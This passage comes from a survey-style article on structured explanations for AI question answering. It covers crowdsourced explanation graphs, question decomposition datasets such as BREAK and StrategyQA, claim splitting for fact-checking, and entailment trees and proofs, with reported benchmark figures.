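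As a compromise, they had workers choose a relation from a ConceptNet-based list and write whatever they liked on either side of it. For the flashlight, one worker chose "is used for" and wrote "Batteries is used for flashlights", then used "is created by" to link power to batteries and "is a way of" to link changing the batteries to getting the power back. The grammar is poor, but the reasoning is easy to follow, and other workers gave the explanation a top rating. The fixed relations don't prevent bad explanations. For a question in which the rain eases and someone goes for a walk, one worker wrote only that the rain has a fresh smell. To explain that a team lost because its best player was injured, another wrote "The team causes the injury."

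The dataset has 9,747 explanations for 1,500 questions. Five workers rated each explanation on a scale of one to five. Only 44% of the explanations scored at least 3.5, but 98% of the questions have at least one that did. Most explanations are too short to form much of a graph, since 61% consist of a single statement.

Because workers choose their own wording, two of them may also use different phrases for the same thing, which leaves their statements unconnected. Brassard and colleagues used a language model to score how similar the phrases were. They merged pairs scoring above 0.85, such as "shadow" and "shadows", and linked pairs between 0.60 and 0.85, such as "sun" and "under the sun". This produced a larger graph that combines several people's reasons, though no one wrote or approved it as a whole.

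Exact matching doesn't work well with this format. Han and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered every COPA-SSE question correctly when given two examples, but none of its explanations exactly matched the gold one. Both sides of every link are worded freely, so one would expect this result even if many of the explanations were good.

### Answering with a scrambled graph

Some question-answering models combine a text model with a second component that processes part of ConceptNet. This component weights some paths through the graph more heavily than others, and researchers have presented the highest-weighted path as an explanation of the answer. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested whether the content of the graph matters. They trained models with the original ConceptNet, froze them, and then altered the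 graph throughout. The table shows the accuracy of one model, MHGRN, on two sets of questions.

| Version of ConceptNet | CommonsenseQA (%) | OpenBookQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No graph (text model only) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Relations replaced with implausible ones | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Links moved to other phrases | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
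| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |

On OpenBookQA, no change to the graph affected accuracy much, even deleting nearly all of it, so the model can hardly have been reasoning from the deleted links. When Raman and colleagues replaced everything the text model received from the graph with zeros, accuracy was still 66.4%, well above the 62.0% of the model trained without a graph. Perhaps training with the graph had improved the rest of the model.

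On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the four simple alterations removed the whole benefit of the graph, so the model was using something in it. Only the trained program preserved more than half of the benefit. It could choose only from the least plausible relations, but Raman and colleagues had rewarded it for keeping the model accurate, so its changes weren't random and may have preserved patterns that the model could use but people couldn't read. Even so, the model was nearly as accurate with a graph full of implausible statements as with a sensible one.

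The highlighted paths weren't convincing either. Three people rated paths for questions that MHGRN had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph averaged about 0.36 for whether they made sense and about 0.1 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed only slightly, but ratings this low make it hard to believe that the paths explain the answers. Even a sensible path may not be the reason for the answer, and testing that requires changing the graph to see whether the answer changes.

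*The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, 2026) did this with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The questions were about encyclopedic facts rather than commonsense rules, and each prompt contained 50 facts from a knowledge graph. Replacing all the facts not needed for the answer with unrelated ones changed the answer score by only 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing all 50 facts cut the score from 0.627 to 0.231 when the models could also use their own knowledge. Unlike MHGRN on OpenBookQA, these models depended on the content of the graph.

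The models depended on the graph mainly when they didn't already know the answer. With the wrong facts, the score was 0.551 on questions that the models could answer without any graph and 0.006 on the others. So on a familiar question, a model may cite a correct path through the graph even though it answered from memory. Canedo also measured evidence faithfulness, the paper's term for the share of cited facts that were in the prompt. It was 0.914 with the original facts and 0.888 after the unneeded ones were replaced, but it doesn't test whether the model used the facts it cited.

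## Decomposition into smaller questions and claims

A decomposition can consist entirely of questions, so a person can write one without knowing the answers, whereas they would need to know facts and rules to write them down. The steps are ordered, later steps can refer to earlier results, and the last step returns the answer to the original question. People can also split a long claim into smaller claims and check each one separately, which is a common way to look for errors in text from language models.

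### Steps stated in the question

Wolfson, Geva and colleagues (2020), in *BREAK It Down*, collected decompositions for 83,978 questions from ten existing datasets about databases, images and text. For "How many states border Colorado?", the decomposition in BREAK is:

1. Return Colorado
2. Return border states of #1
3. Return the number of #2

Here "#1" stands for the result of step 1. Each step performs one of 13 operations, such as selecting a set of things, filtering it, counting it or comparing two numbers. Workers saw only the question, not the database, image or text it was about. They could use the question's words (or other forms of them), 66 function words such as "if" and "for each", and references to earlier steps.

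Experts judged 97.4% of a sample of 500 decompositions correct. One incorrect decomposition was for a question about private institutions founded after 1990. The worker listed the institutions founded after 1990, listed the private ones, and combined the two lists, so the result included institutions that met only one condition. A reader can find this mistake in the steps, but would have trouble noticing it in a bare list of names.

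Two correct decompositions of the same question can look quite different. For a question about Thursday flights from Atlanta to Baltimore on any airline, one decomposition applies each condition separately and takes five steps. Another puts both cities in the first step and returns the same flights in three.

Decompositions can also help find evidence. Wolfson and colleagues tested this by searching Wikipedia for the two paragraphs needed to answer each HotpotQA question. Searching with the whole question found both paragraphs 46.3% of the time, while searching separately for each human-written step found them 59.2% of the time. The F1 of a BERT-based model's answers rose from 43.3 to 52.4.

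### Steps that have to be inferred

BREAK's restricted vocabulary can't express a plan that the question doesn't already contain. Geva and colleagues turned this limit into a rule of thumb for StrategyQA, where reasoning counts as implicit if the steps need content words that aren't in the question. One of their examples is "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" The paper gives only the steps, so the answers in the table were added for illustration.

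| Step | Illustrative answer |
|---|---|
| 1. What kind of battery does a Toyota Prius use? | Nickel–metal hydride, in many models |
| 2. What type of material is #1 made out of? | Nickel, among other things |
| 3. What is the melting point of #2? | About 1,455 °C for nickel |
| 4. Can a microwave's temperature reach at least #3? | No, since a kitchen microwave rarely heats food much above 100 °C |

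The question doesn't mention materials or temperatures, so the writer had to think of comparing a melting point with the heat of a microwave. The resulting plan makes clear what to look up, but it doesn't include a reason for treating the battery as a single material. A real battery also contains plastic, which melts at a much lower temperature, and someone who counts a melted casing as a melted battery might answer Yes. A microwave oven also has no fixed temperature, because the heating depends on what is inside. A reader can follow the steps easily but still has to work out whether they settle the question.

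Geva and colleagues built the dataset in three stages. First, workers received the title of a Wikipedia page, such as "Silk", and a required answer, yes or no. They wrote a question with that answer, and listed the facts needed to reach it. Software rejected more than half of the questions as too easy for models of the time. Second, workers saw the question, the answer and the facts, and wrote the decomposition. They also had to name a Wikipedia page for each step, which discouraged steps that nobody could look up. Third, three workers searched Wikipedia for paragraphs that answered each step. Geva and colleagues dropped 55 questions with incorrect answers, which left 2,780.

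To test whether people choose the same strategy, two workers each decomposed the same 50 questions. They followed the same strategy in 44 cases. This may overstate how often people agree independently, since workers at this stage normally see the facts provided by the question's writer. In another test, experts answered 100 questions and could reveal the decomposition if they wanted to. They revealed it for only 14% of the questions, and their explanations matched the recorded strategy 86% of the time. These experts were the paper's authors, so they knew what kind of strategy to expect. Still, both tests suggest that people usually choose the same strategy. All 50 pairs of decompositions also ended in the same answer, so a less common strategy can still be correct.

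StrategyQA's original scores, from 2021, are now out of date. People answered 87% of the questions correctly, and the best ordinary baseline answered about 66%. A RoBERTa model given the correct paragraphs reached 70.7%, and answering the human-written steps one by one raised this only to 72.0%.

When asked whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, a model trained to write decompositions planned to find the sea's maximum depth, find how deep a lifeboat can dive, and compare the two. The references are correct and the steps are in a sensible order, but lifeboats don't dive. The model had applied a strategy that would suit a submarine, and the format didn't require it to justify the comparison.

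### Right answers with wrong parts

Both datasets record the steps for answering a question more fully than the answers to those steps. *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?* (2022) notes that BREAK has no reference answers for its intermediate steps. StrategyQA supplies paragraphs that should contain them. To test whether a model can carry out a plan, researchers therefore have to collect answers to the individual steps.

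*Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) tested three models on multi-hop questions and on two sub-questions for each. Software proposed the sub-questions, and annotators checked them. When the models answered the whole question correctly, they often got at least one of its sub-questions wrong.

*Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (2022) found the same pattern in models that generate free-text answers. When these models failed one part of a question, they still answered the whole question correctly in 4–46% of cases in one set of results and 15–75% in another, depending on which part they failed. Success on the whole question was most closely related to success on the last part. This is consistent with the shortcuts in HotpotQA, where the last step alone often identifies the answer.

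A model may answer the whole question correctly but get a sub-question wrong for reasons other than taking a shortcut. It may have misread the sub-question, or learned the combined fact, such as the birthplace of a particular film's director, directly in training. If the whole question has a yes/no answer, the model will be right about half the time by guessing.

The opposite failure is the compositionality gap, where a model answers the sub-questions correctly but gets the whole question wrong. *Composition Collapse* (2026) argues that the usual measure of this gap mixes failure to combine facts with unreliable knowledge of those facts, since a model may answer a sub-question correctly once and fail when the wording changes. The paper's test therefore first checks that the model gives consistent answers to several paraphrases of each fact. Training on chains of one length closed most of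 the remaining gap at that length but helped much less with slightly longer or shorter chains, so the models probably hadn't learned a general way to combine facts.

The wording of the combined question can also affect results. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, rephrasing the 20 two-step questions raised one model's score from 12 to 14.

### How errors accumulate

A model that does work through the steps has more chances to go wrong. If each of *n* steps is correct with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, the probability that all of them are correct is *pⁿ*. For four steps at 95%:

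0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

For ten steps, the result is about 0.60. Real steps are seldom independent, since a single misreading can cause errors in several. Without assuming independence, the four-step figure could be anywhere from 0.80 (if no two errors ever occur together) to 0.95 (if they always do). The final answer can also be correct despite a wrong step, as in the Aristotle example, where one step dated the laptop to the 19th century.

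*Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* describes a way to isolate errors caused by a model's earlier wrong answers. The model answers the first sub-question, and its answer goes into the second. It then answers the whole question, given both sub-questions and its answers to them. A second run supplies the correct answers at each step, so the difference in accuracy between the two runs measures the effect of the model's earlier mistakes.

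### Splitting a claim into parts

The parts of a claim should meet several conditions. Coverage means that the parts together include everything in the original claim. Necessity means that the original claim entails each part, so none of them adds anything new. Non-redundancy means that no part entails another. For a claim *C* with parts *C*₁ to *C*ₙ:

coverage: *C*₁ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₙ ⇒ *C*

necessity: *C* ⇒ *C*ᵢ for every part

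non-redundancy: *C*ᵢ does not entail *C*ⱼ for any two different parts

A fourth condition, atomicity, means that no part can be split further.

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, use the sentence "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" as an example of splitting a sentence into claims. A good split has two claims: that the flag has 50 stars and that it has 13 stripes. Omitting the stripes fails on coverage. Adding that the flag has a blue corner fails on necessity, because this is true but isn't in the sentence. Adding that the flag has stars is redundant. They would leave out "iconic" because nobody can verify it, so their version of coverage includes only what a fact-checker could test.

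Fact-checking systems often accept a claim only if every part passes. Under this rule, incomplete coverage can let a false claim pass. For example, the claim that the US flag has 50 stars and 12 stripes will pass if the list of parts omits the number of stripes, which is 13. An unnecessary part has the opposite effect, because it can fail and cause the system to reject a true claim.

Atomicity is the hardest condition to define. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into one claim for each state, but Metropolitansky and Larson point out that it could be split further, into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". They leave atomicity out of their scoring, partly because earlier studies found that finer splits don't consistently improve fact-checking. BREAK avoids the problem by allowing one operation from a fixed list per step, but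 ordinary claims have no such list.

Splitting can also remove context. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. A fact-checker who sees only the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" might think it is false after finding that Smith opposes rules on healthcare.

### Splitting needs checking to be useful

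*CLATTER* (Eliav, Cattan and colleagues, 2025) instructs models to split a claim into parts, look for evidence about each part in a source text, and accept the claim only if the source supports every part. In one example, the claim was that charity can be wrong when it is done with the wrong intentions or perpetuates dependency. The model found support for only one of these parts, so it rejected the claim.

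Two of the authors scored the reasoning of two models by hand, using 40 claims with and without these instructions.

| Measure | DeepSeek-R1, without → with | QwQ-32B-Preview, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per claim | 1.55 → 2.97 | 1.67 → 2.95 |
| Necessity (parts entailed by the claim) | 97% → 96% | 98% → 98% |
| Coverage (claims with nothing left out) | 90% → 92% | 92% → 95% |
| Parts with correct evidence | 72% → 97% | 68% → 98% |
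| Parts judged correctly | 85% → 90% | 90% → 99% |
| Verdict consistent with the parts | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

The models were already good at splitting claims, and the big improvement was in finding the right evidence. In a test of eight models on three datasets, telling them only to split the claim slightly lowered average accuracy on the whole claim, from 74.1% to 73.3%. The full instructions, which also required evidence for each part, raised it to 76.4%.

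Splitting a claim can do harm if its parts are checked poorly. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) trained a small model to split claims, rewarding it for coverage, necessity and non-overlapping parts. All three rewards are needed, because a model that returned the original claim would score well on the first two, and one that listed unrelated claims would score well on the third. The trained model did well by these measures, but its splits lowered the accuracy of all seven fact-checking systems tested, by 0.1 to 6.6 points. GPT-4's splits improved three systems, worsened three and left one unchanged. Huang attributes the harm to the requirement that every part pass, since some parts are inessential and hard to verify. By the earlier arithmetic, even a checker that correctly accepts 95% of true parts would reject a true four-part claim about 19% of the time.

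### Where current models fail

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat et al., 2026) uses decomposition to estimate the probability that an AI agent, a model that carries out a task through many actions, has succeeded. Another model splits the claim that the agent succeeded into smaller claims. For a programming task, these might be that the reported bug is gone and that there are no new defects. The model also restates general claims in terms of the particular task, such as "the modified loop processes every intended index exactly once". It then attaches evidence from the record of the agent's actions and gives each of the smallest claims a probability. The product of these probabilities is the confidence that the agent succeeded. In one office task, the main requirements each received 0.93–0.96, but their product was 0.71, and further claims about data integrity and company policy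 reduced it to 0.58.

King and colleagues had three models judge 300 of these graphs by testing the entailments between claims, much as RDTE does for steps in entailment trees. On programming tasks, coverage was 92–99% for graphs from GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the judge, and 67–82% for graphs from the smaller Qwen-3.8 27B. The graphs failed most often on necessity and restatement. On office tasks, 65–80% of GPT-5.6 Sol's parts were necessary, compared with 42–64% of Qwen's. Restated claims kept their original meaning in 37–74% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol and 14–48% for Qwen. The judges disagree so much that the ranking of the conditions is more reliable than the exact figures.

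Necessity was far higher in CLATTER, at 96% or more, perhaps partly because people did the scoring. But the tasks also differ, as BREAK and StrategyQA do. A model splitting a sentence can find the parts in its wording, but one splitting "the agent succeeded" has to decide what success requires, and can easily add a requirement the user never had.

The graphs were useful despite these faults. King and colleagues measured the gap between stated confidence and the agents' success rate. The gap was 0.38 when Qwen was told to decompose the claim in its reasoning and give one overall figure, and 0.35 when it built the graph first but still gave one figure. Scoring each small claim and multiplying the scores reduced the gap to 0.10. As in CLATTER, most of the benefit came from checking the smaller claims individually.

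Some of that benefit may come simply from the fact that multiplying probabilities lowers confidence, since the model was overconfident to begin with. The product was slightly worse than the single figure at ranking successful runs above failed ones (0.68 against 0.73, where 0.5 is chance). On the office tasks, a standard correction for overconfidence reduced the product's advantage in calibration from 0.33 to 0.11.

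The graph also helps a user find out why an estimate is wrong. In one run, an agent tried to give a support case a status that the system didn't allow, then corrected it and completed the task. The graph included the failed attempt but not the correction, so the claim about following company policy scored 0.10 and the whole run scored 0.08. A user who saw only the 0.08 would probably have discarded the work. With the graph, the user can go to the claim that caused the low score, look up the step it cites, and find the correction.

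## Entailment trees and formal proofs

A decomposition can have all the right parts and still not settle the question, as the plan about the Toyota battery showed. A proof avoids this problem because every conclusion must follow from the statements cited for it. An entailment tree has the same structure as a proof but uses an everyday standard for what follows, so people have to judge its steps.

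### Proofs in simple English

*Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (Clark, Tafjord and Richardson, 2020) introduced RuleTaker, a set of small puzzles with objective answers. In one puzzle, Bob is big and round, big people are rough, and all rough people are green, so "Bob is green" is true. Another rule says that people who are young and round are kind, but nothing in the puzzle implies that Bob is young. "Bob is kind" is therefore false under the closed-world assumption, which treats any statement without a proof as false. It would be unknown under the open-world assumption.

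Software generates each puzzle's facts and rules in a formal language, derives everything that follows from them, and then uses templates to turn the facts and rules into English. The answers are therefore correct by construction. In ordinary entailment datasets, a conclusion counts as entailed if it is something "a person would typically infer", which can include unsound steps, as Clark and colleagues point out.

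A RoBERTa model trained on puzzles of up to three steps answered 97.6% of five-step questions correctly, but its answers didn't always depend on the facts needed for the proof. When Clark and colleagues removed sentences that were essential to proving a true statement, the model changed its answer only 81% of the time, whereas a formal theorem prover would have changed it every time.

RuleTaker models return only an answer. Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2020), in *ProofWriter*, trained a model to produce a proof as well. In one of their puzzles, the facts include that Charlie is blue and that Charlie is big. The proof that Charlie is quiet takes three steps:

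1. Charlie is blue, and anyone who is blue is kind, so Charlie is kind.
2. Charlie is kind, and kind people are young, so Charlie is young.
3. Charlie is big and young, and anyone who is big and young is quiet, so Charlie is quiet.

Step 3 fails without the fact that Charlie is big. The puzzle has another rule for concluding that someone is big, but it applies only to young people who aren't kind. "Charlie is quiet" would then be false under the closed-world assumption and unknown under the open-world one.

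On questions that needed five steps, ProofWriter gave the right answer 99.3% of the time but a fully correct proof only 86.4% of the time. An earlier system, PRover, did equally well on answers but got only 65.1% of the proofs right. A proof counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference. This did not penalize unusual but valid proofs, because software had listed every possible proof of every answer, more than 3,000 for some questions.

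One version of ProofWriter writes the answer and the whole proof at once, so the proof could be a rationalization. Another version derives a single new fact, adds it to the puzzle, and repeats until nothing new follows. Tafjord and colleagues call its proofs faithful because they consist of steps the model actually took, although how the network produced any single step remains unexplained. The step-by-step version also did better on long proofs. After training on puzzles of up to three steps, it got 87.8% of five-step proofs right, compared with 27.4% for the all-at-once version. But it is inefficient because it derives everything it can before looking for the answer.

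### Proofs written by people

*FOLIO* (Schoelkopf, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) collected reasoning problems that people had written in more natural English, with translations into first-order logic, a formal language with symbols such as ∀ ("for all") and → ("if … then"). Each conclusion is true, false or uncertain given the premises. *P-FOLIO* (Yu, Han and colleagues, 2024) added 1,430 English proofs by six students with a background in logic. For each step, the students cited one or two earlier statements, wrote what followed and named the rule of inference.

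*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (Ansari and Liza, 2026) includes a short example about a monitor called LG34. The table shows the example in simplified notation.

| Statement | In logic | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. All monitors in the lab are cheaper than their original prices. | ∀x (Lab(x) → Cheaper(x)) | Premise |
| 2. If a monitor is cheaper than its original price, its resolution is 1080p. | ∀x (Cheaper(x) → HD(x)) | Premise |
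| 3. LG34 is in the lab. | Lab(LG34) | Premise |
| 4. LG34 is cheaper than its original price. | Cheaper(LG34) | 1 and 3 |
| 5. LG34 has a resolution of 1080p. | HD(LG34) | 2 and 4 |

Premises *S* strictly entail a conclusion *C*, written *S* ⊨ *C*, if *C* is true in every possible situation in which all of *S* is true. Statement 2 is false of real monitors, but that doesn't affect whether the steps are valid. Writing the premises in logic also exposes the assumption that LG34 is a monitor, which is part of Lab(x), "x is a monitor in the lab", but not of the English premise.

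The students took about five minutes on average to write proofs of up to five steps, and about an hour to write longer ones. Yu and colleagues therefore recorded only one proof per problem, although their pilot study had shown that people sometimes prove the same conclusion in different ways.

The example proof in the P-FOLIO paper, about a building called the LaLaurie House, has two citation mistakes. One premise is that the house is a creepy haunted house or a terrifying Halloween building. From this, the annotator concludes that it either isn't a skyscraper or is a terrifying Halloween building. This follows because an earlier step establishes that creepy haunted houses aren't skyscrapers. But the annotator cited a different step, about terrifying Halloween buildings, and made the opposite mistake in the next step. The overall argument still works, so a reader could easily miss both errors.

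The proof is also stilted because the instructions did not allow arguing by cases. Most people would say the house is a creepy haunted house either way, since every terrifying Halloween building is one. The annotator instead had to derive that the house is "a creepy haunted house or a creepy haunted house" and then simplify that statement.

Ansari and Liza found that faulty citations are common. They used a language model to translate the steps of 386 proofs into logic, and a solver to test whether each step followed from the statements cited for it. Only 202 proofs passed, even though the students had checked each other's work. Of the 230 steps that failed, 191 followed from the problem's full set of premises. Ansari and Liza traced 21 of the other 39 to human reasoning errors and the rest to mistakes in translation or in the dataset. Some of the 191 may also involve bad reasoning, since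 a faulty inference can still reach a statement that the premises support.

### How annotators built EntailmentBank

School science questions don't come with a complete set of premises, and few people would explain the answers in formal logic. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses the everyday standard of what a person would typically infer. Its dataset, EntailmentBank, has 1,840 trees with 5,881 steps, and most of the facts come from WorldTree.

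One question is about a bar of chocolate that melts in the sun, and the answer is that its shape changes. An entailment tree can derive this answer from two intermediate conclusions, that solid chocolate has a definite shape and that melted chocolate has a variable one. These conclusions follow from general facts, such as the fact that solids have a definite shape.

Three trained annotators, all students, built the trees with a drag-and-drop tool. For each question, the tool displayed a pool of facts that might be relevant, and the annotator picked out those likely to be useful. The annotator then worked upwards from the leaves, writing a conclusion for each group of facts, until a conclusion answered the question. Annotators could add facts that the pool lacked. A different person then reviewed each step. Each tree took about 20 minutes on average, and the whole dataset took about 600 paid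 hours.

Each step was supposed to make a single inference, and each tree was supposed to include everything a young child would need to know. About a third of the steps in a sample apply a scientific rule to a case. Others replace a general term with a specific one. For example, light reflects off reflective objects and a mirror is a reflective object, so light reflects off a mirror. The average tree has 7.6 statements and 3.2 steps. Half have only one or two steps, but the largest have 17.

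### Comparing a tree with the gold tree

Dalvi and colleagues trained T5 models to build trees in three tasks. In Task 1, the model receives the question, the answer and exactly the facts in the gold tree's leaves. In Task 2, it also receives irrelevant facts. In Task 3, the facts have to be found in the whole collection, so a search program first picks out 25. On average, this program found only 66% of the facts that the gold tree needed.

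Two trees can contain the same conclusion in different words, so the scoring software first aligns the model's intermediate conclusions with the gold ones. It does this by comparing the leaves beneath them. For two sets of leaves *A* and *B*, the Jaccard similarity is the number of leaves in both sets divided by the number in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Suppose one of the model's conclusions rests on leaves 1, 2 and 3. Its similarity to a gold conclusion that rests on leaves 1 and 2 is 2/3, and its similarity to one that rests on leaves 3 and 4 is 1/4. The software pairs it with the gold conclusion that rests on leaves 1 and 2. It then calculates four scores:

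- The leaf score is an F1 for using the same facts as the gold tree.
- The step score is an F1 for drawing each conclusion from exactly the same statements.
- The intermediate score is an F1 for writing conclusions with roughly the same meaning as the gold ones, according to BLEURT, a trained model that rates how similar two sentences are.
- The overall score is 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise.

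| Task | Leaves (F1) | Steps (F1) | Intermediate conclusions (F1) | Fully correct trees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Gold facts only | 99.0 | 51.5 | 71.2 | 35.3 |
| 2. Gold facts and irrelevant ones | 89.1 | 41.4 | 66.2 | 25.6 |
| 3. Whole collection | 39.9 | 7.4 | 35.9 | 2.9 |

In Task 2, 69 of the 87 fully correct trees had only one step, by my calculation from the published breakdown.

 

The overall score also rejects good trees, because the same premises can often be grouped in more than one valid way. The argument about Aristotle's laptop can serve as an illustration:

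Gold tree: his death date + the laptop's date + the rule → Aristotle did not use a laptop

Model's tree: his death date + the laptop's date → he died before laptops appeared; that + the rule → Aristotle did not use a laptop

Both trees use the same three leaves, so the leaf score is 100%. The step score is 0 because neither of the model's steps has exactly the same three premises as the gold step. Yet the model's tree is valid, and arguably easier to follow. Dalvi and colleagues judged 50 of the Task 1 trees by hand and accepted 58%, whereas about 36% pass the automatic scoring. Because the sample is small, the 58% could be off by about 14 points either way, but even the low end is above the automatic figure.

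Many of the rejected trees contained real errors. For a question about whether a person can see someone in a dark room, the model had the right facts but combined them badly. It concluded that because one person was in the dark room and another was looking into it, the second could see the first, which contradicts the answer the model was supposed to explain.

### Results since 2021

*SEER* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024) raised the share of fully correct trees to 40.6% on Task 1, 34.7% on Task 2 and 12.9% on Task 3. It used reinforcement learning to train a T5 model much smaller than the one Dalvi and colleagues had used. GPT-4 got about 11% on Task 3, depending slightly on the prompt.

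These figures probably understate how many valid trees the models can build, and the comparison may favour the T5 model. During training, SEER gives a reward of 1 for a step that matches the gold tree, −0.5 for a step that the final tree doesn't use, and −1 for any other step. A valid regrouping therefore receives the same penalty as a mistake. A model trained this way learns the annotators' habits along with their reasoning, and GPT-4 had no such training.

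Human judgements of individual steps avoid this problem. In *Faithful Question Answering with Monte-Carlo Planning* (2023), people judged 66.0% of steps valid for a system built to search for good trees but only 38.3% for ChatGPT, although ChatGPT often chose the right answer.

*ARCHE* (Li, Liu et al., 2025) used no gold trees. It gave ten models the introductions of 70 scientific articles, along with points from the papers cited there, and asked for a tree of the reasoning behind each article's main idea. The models had to label each step as deduction (applying a rule to a case), induction (generalizing from cases) or abduction (proposing an explanation for an observation). Three of the ten models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) then voted on whether each step was valid, so they were partly judging their own work. Their joint verdicts matched human judgments more than 88% of the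 time.

Gemini 2.5 Pro with its thinking mode had the highest share of valid steps, 41.4%. Claude Opus 4's valid steps included the most key terms from the articles, 69.7%, but only 24.2% of its steps were valid. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accuracy and coverage. The trade-off doesn't hold for all ten models, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had the two lowest scores on both measures. A step with the wrong kind of label also counted as invalid, so some failures were in the format, not the reasoning. All ten models are well behind those of late 2026.

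### What counts as a valid step

Judging steps one by one requires a standard, and "what a person would typically infer" leaves much room for disagreement. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) looked for a better standard in informal logic, the study of everyday arguments. Informal logicians have long assessed arguments by whether the premises are relevant, acceptable, and together sufficient.

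Weir and colleagues turned these criteria into scales from 1 to 5 and added another for redundancy, since a program that searches for proofs wastes computation if it proves the same thing twice. The resulting dataset, RDTE (Recognizing Decompositional Textual Entailment), contains about 1,000 single steps, each with a conclusion and two or three premises.

| Scale | Applies to | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
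|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Each premise | Off topic | Fully relevant to the conclusion |
| Acceptability (scored as factuality) | Each premise | Completely false | True, except perhaps in extreme cases that don't matter to the question |
| Redundancy | Each premise | Repeats another premise | Adds entirely new information |
| Premise sufficiency | The whole step | Malformed, contradictory or completely illogical | Complete and sound, with nothing left implicit |

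The redundancy score is easy to misread because a higher score is better. Relevance and redundancy require different tests, since a premise is irrelevant if it makes no difference even on its own, but redundant if it makes no difference given the other premises.

If any premise scores 3 or less on any scale, the whole step's score for premise sufficiency can't exceed 4. A false premise in an otherwise perfect step reduces that score to 3, and two separate flaws reduce it to 2 or less. A step passes if it scores at least 4, so it may leave out something minor that a ten-year-old would fill in.

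One step concludes that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. Its premises are that changes in the canyon's landscape include becoming wider, that erosion is one process that can change a landscape, and that the Grand Canyon is a landscape. These premises don't establish that erosion caused the widening, even though all three are true and share many words with the conclusion. The third also adds very little. Because of these two flaws, the step scores 2 for premise sufficiency.

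Before discussing their disagreements, annotators gave the same pass or fail verdict 79% of the time.

Two earlier datasets, whose annotators had answered a broad question about whether the reasoning went wrong, reached 70% and 61%. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.53 for RDTE and 0.34 and 0.31 for the earlier datasets. The rubric probably explains much of the difference, but not necessarily all of it, because RDTE's annotators were four of the paper's authors, who had worked out the rules together on practice examples, and the three datasets contain different steps. An alpha of 0.53 also means that the annotators still disagreed often.

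ChatGPT and GPT-4 wrote all the steps. Only 27% passed, and 49% had at least one premise of low relevance. Weir and colleagues deliberately included steps in support of wrong answers, so the pass rate doesn't mean that three quarters of the models' explanations for correct answers were bad. No step for a wrong answer to a science question passed, as one would hope. Some steps for wrong answers to HotpotQA questions did pass. The annotators didn't score acceptability for those questions, because few people know facts such as an actor's year of birth. The steps that passed would support the wrong answer if their premises were true.

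### What the precision costs

A reader can reject one step of a tree or proof without rejecting the rest, and can see which conclusions depended on that step. Producing a tree or proof takes far more work than writing a sentence of free text. At 20 minutes per tree, Dalvi and colleagues covered 1,840 of the 7,787 questions in their source. e-SNLI has about 300 times as many explanations as EntailmentBank has trees. RDTE's rubric has more than 30 conditions to check, and Weir and colleagues had to write a slightly different version for HotpotQA. They expect other subjects to need careful adjustments too.

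Strict checking also rejects good arguments. Weir and colleagues trained a small RoBERTa model on GPT-4's judgements to recognize valid steps. On the science questions, 68% of the steps it accepted were valid, compared with 55% for GPT-4 with the rubric and examples. But it accepted only 57% of the valid steps, whereas GPT-4 accepted 90%. This trade-off can be worthwhile for a program that searches through many possible trees, since it can look for another argument, but it is worse for a person whose sound explanation is rejected. Using models trained on GPT-4's judgements raised the accuracy of one such program, TreeWise, from 72.8% to 79.2% on EntailmentBank questions. The quality of its trees rose from 71.6 to 75.2, but GPT-4 was also the judge of quality, so part of that gain may only reflect agreement with GPT-4.

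Commonsense arguments lose the most in this format because they tolerate exceptions, which someone has to write into the rules of a strict proof. In one puzzle from Clark and colleagues, a bird can fly if it is "not abnormal", and other rules make ostriches and wounded birds abnormal. Arthur is a bird, and nothing in the puzzle makes Arthur abnormal, so Arthur can fly. This conclusion requires the closed-world assumption. Under the open-world assumption, the answer is unknown until someone adds that Arthur isn't abnormal. If Arthur were a penguin, the closed-world proof would still show that Arthur can fly, because no rule mentions penguins.

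Entailment trees can keep words like "usually", but chaining such statements can lead to false conclusions. University students are usually adults, and adults usually have jobs, yet many university students don't. In a milder case from EntailmentBank's own examples, the premises were that an animal's shell is usually hard and that something hard can be used for protection, and the annotator concluded that the shell is usually hard *for* protection. That is probably true, but the premises support only the claim that a shell can protect the animal, not that this is why it is hard.

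A tree also can't represent an objection that someone considered and rejected. Under RDTE's rubric, a premise that contradicts the conclusion can score 5 for relevance, but it reduces the score of the whole step to 1. When a question asks which option is best, annotators must also ignore the word "best", so a tree can pass without giving any reason to prefer its answer to the alternatives. ECQA's explanations are much looser in form but must include such reasons.

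## Dependency graphs of a model's written reasoning

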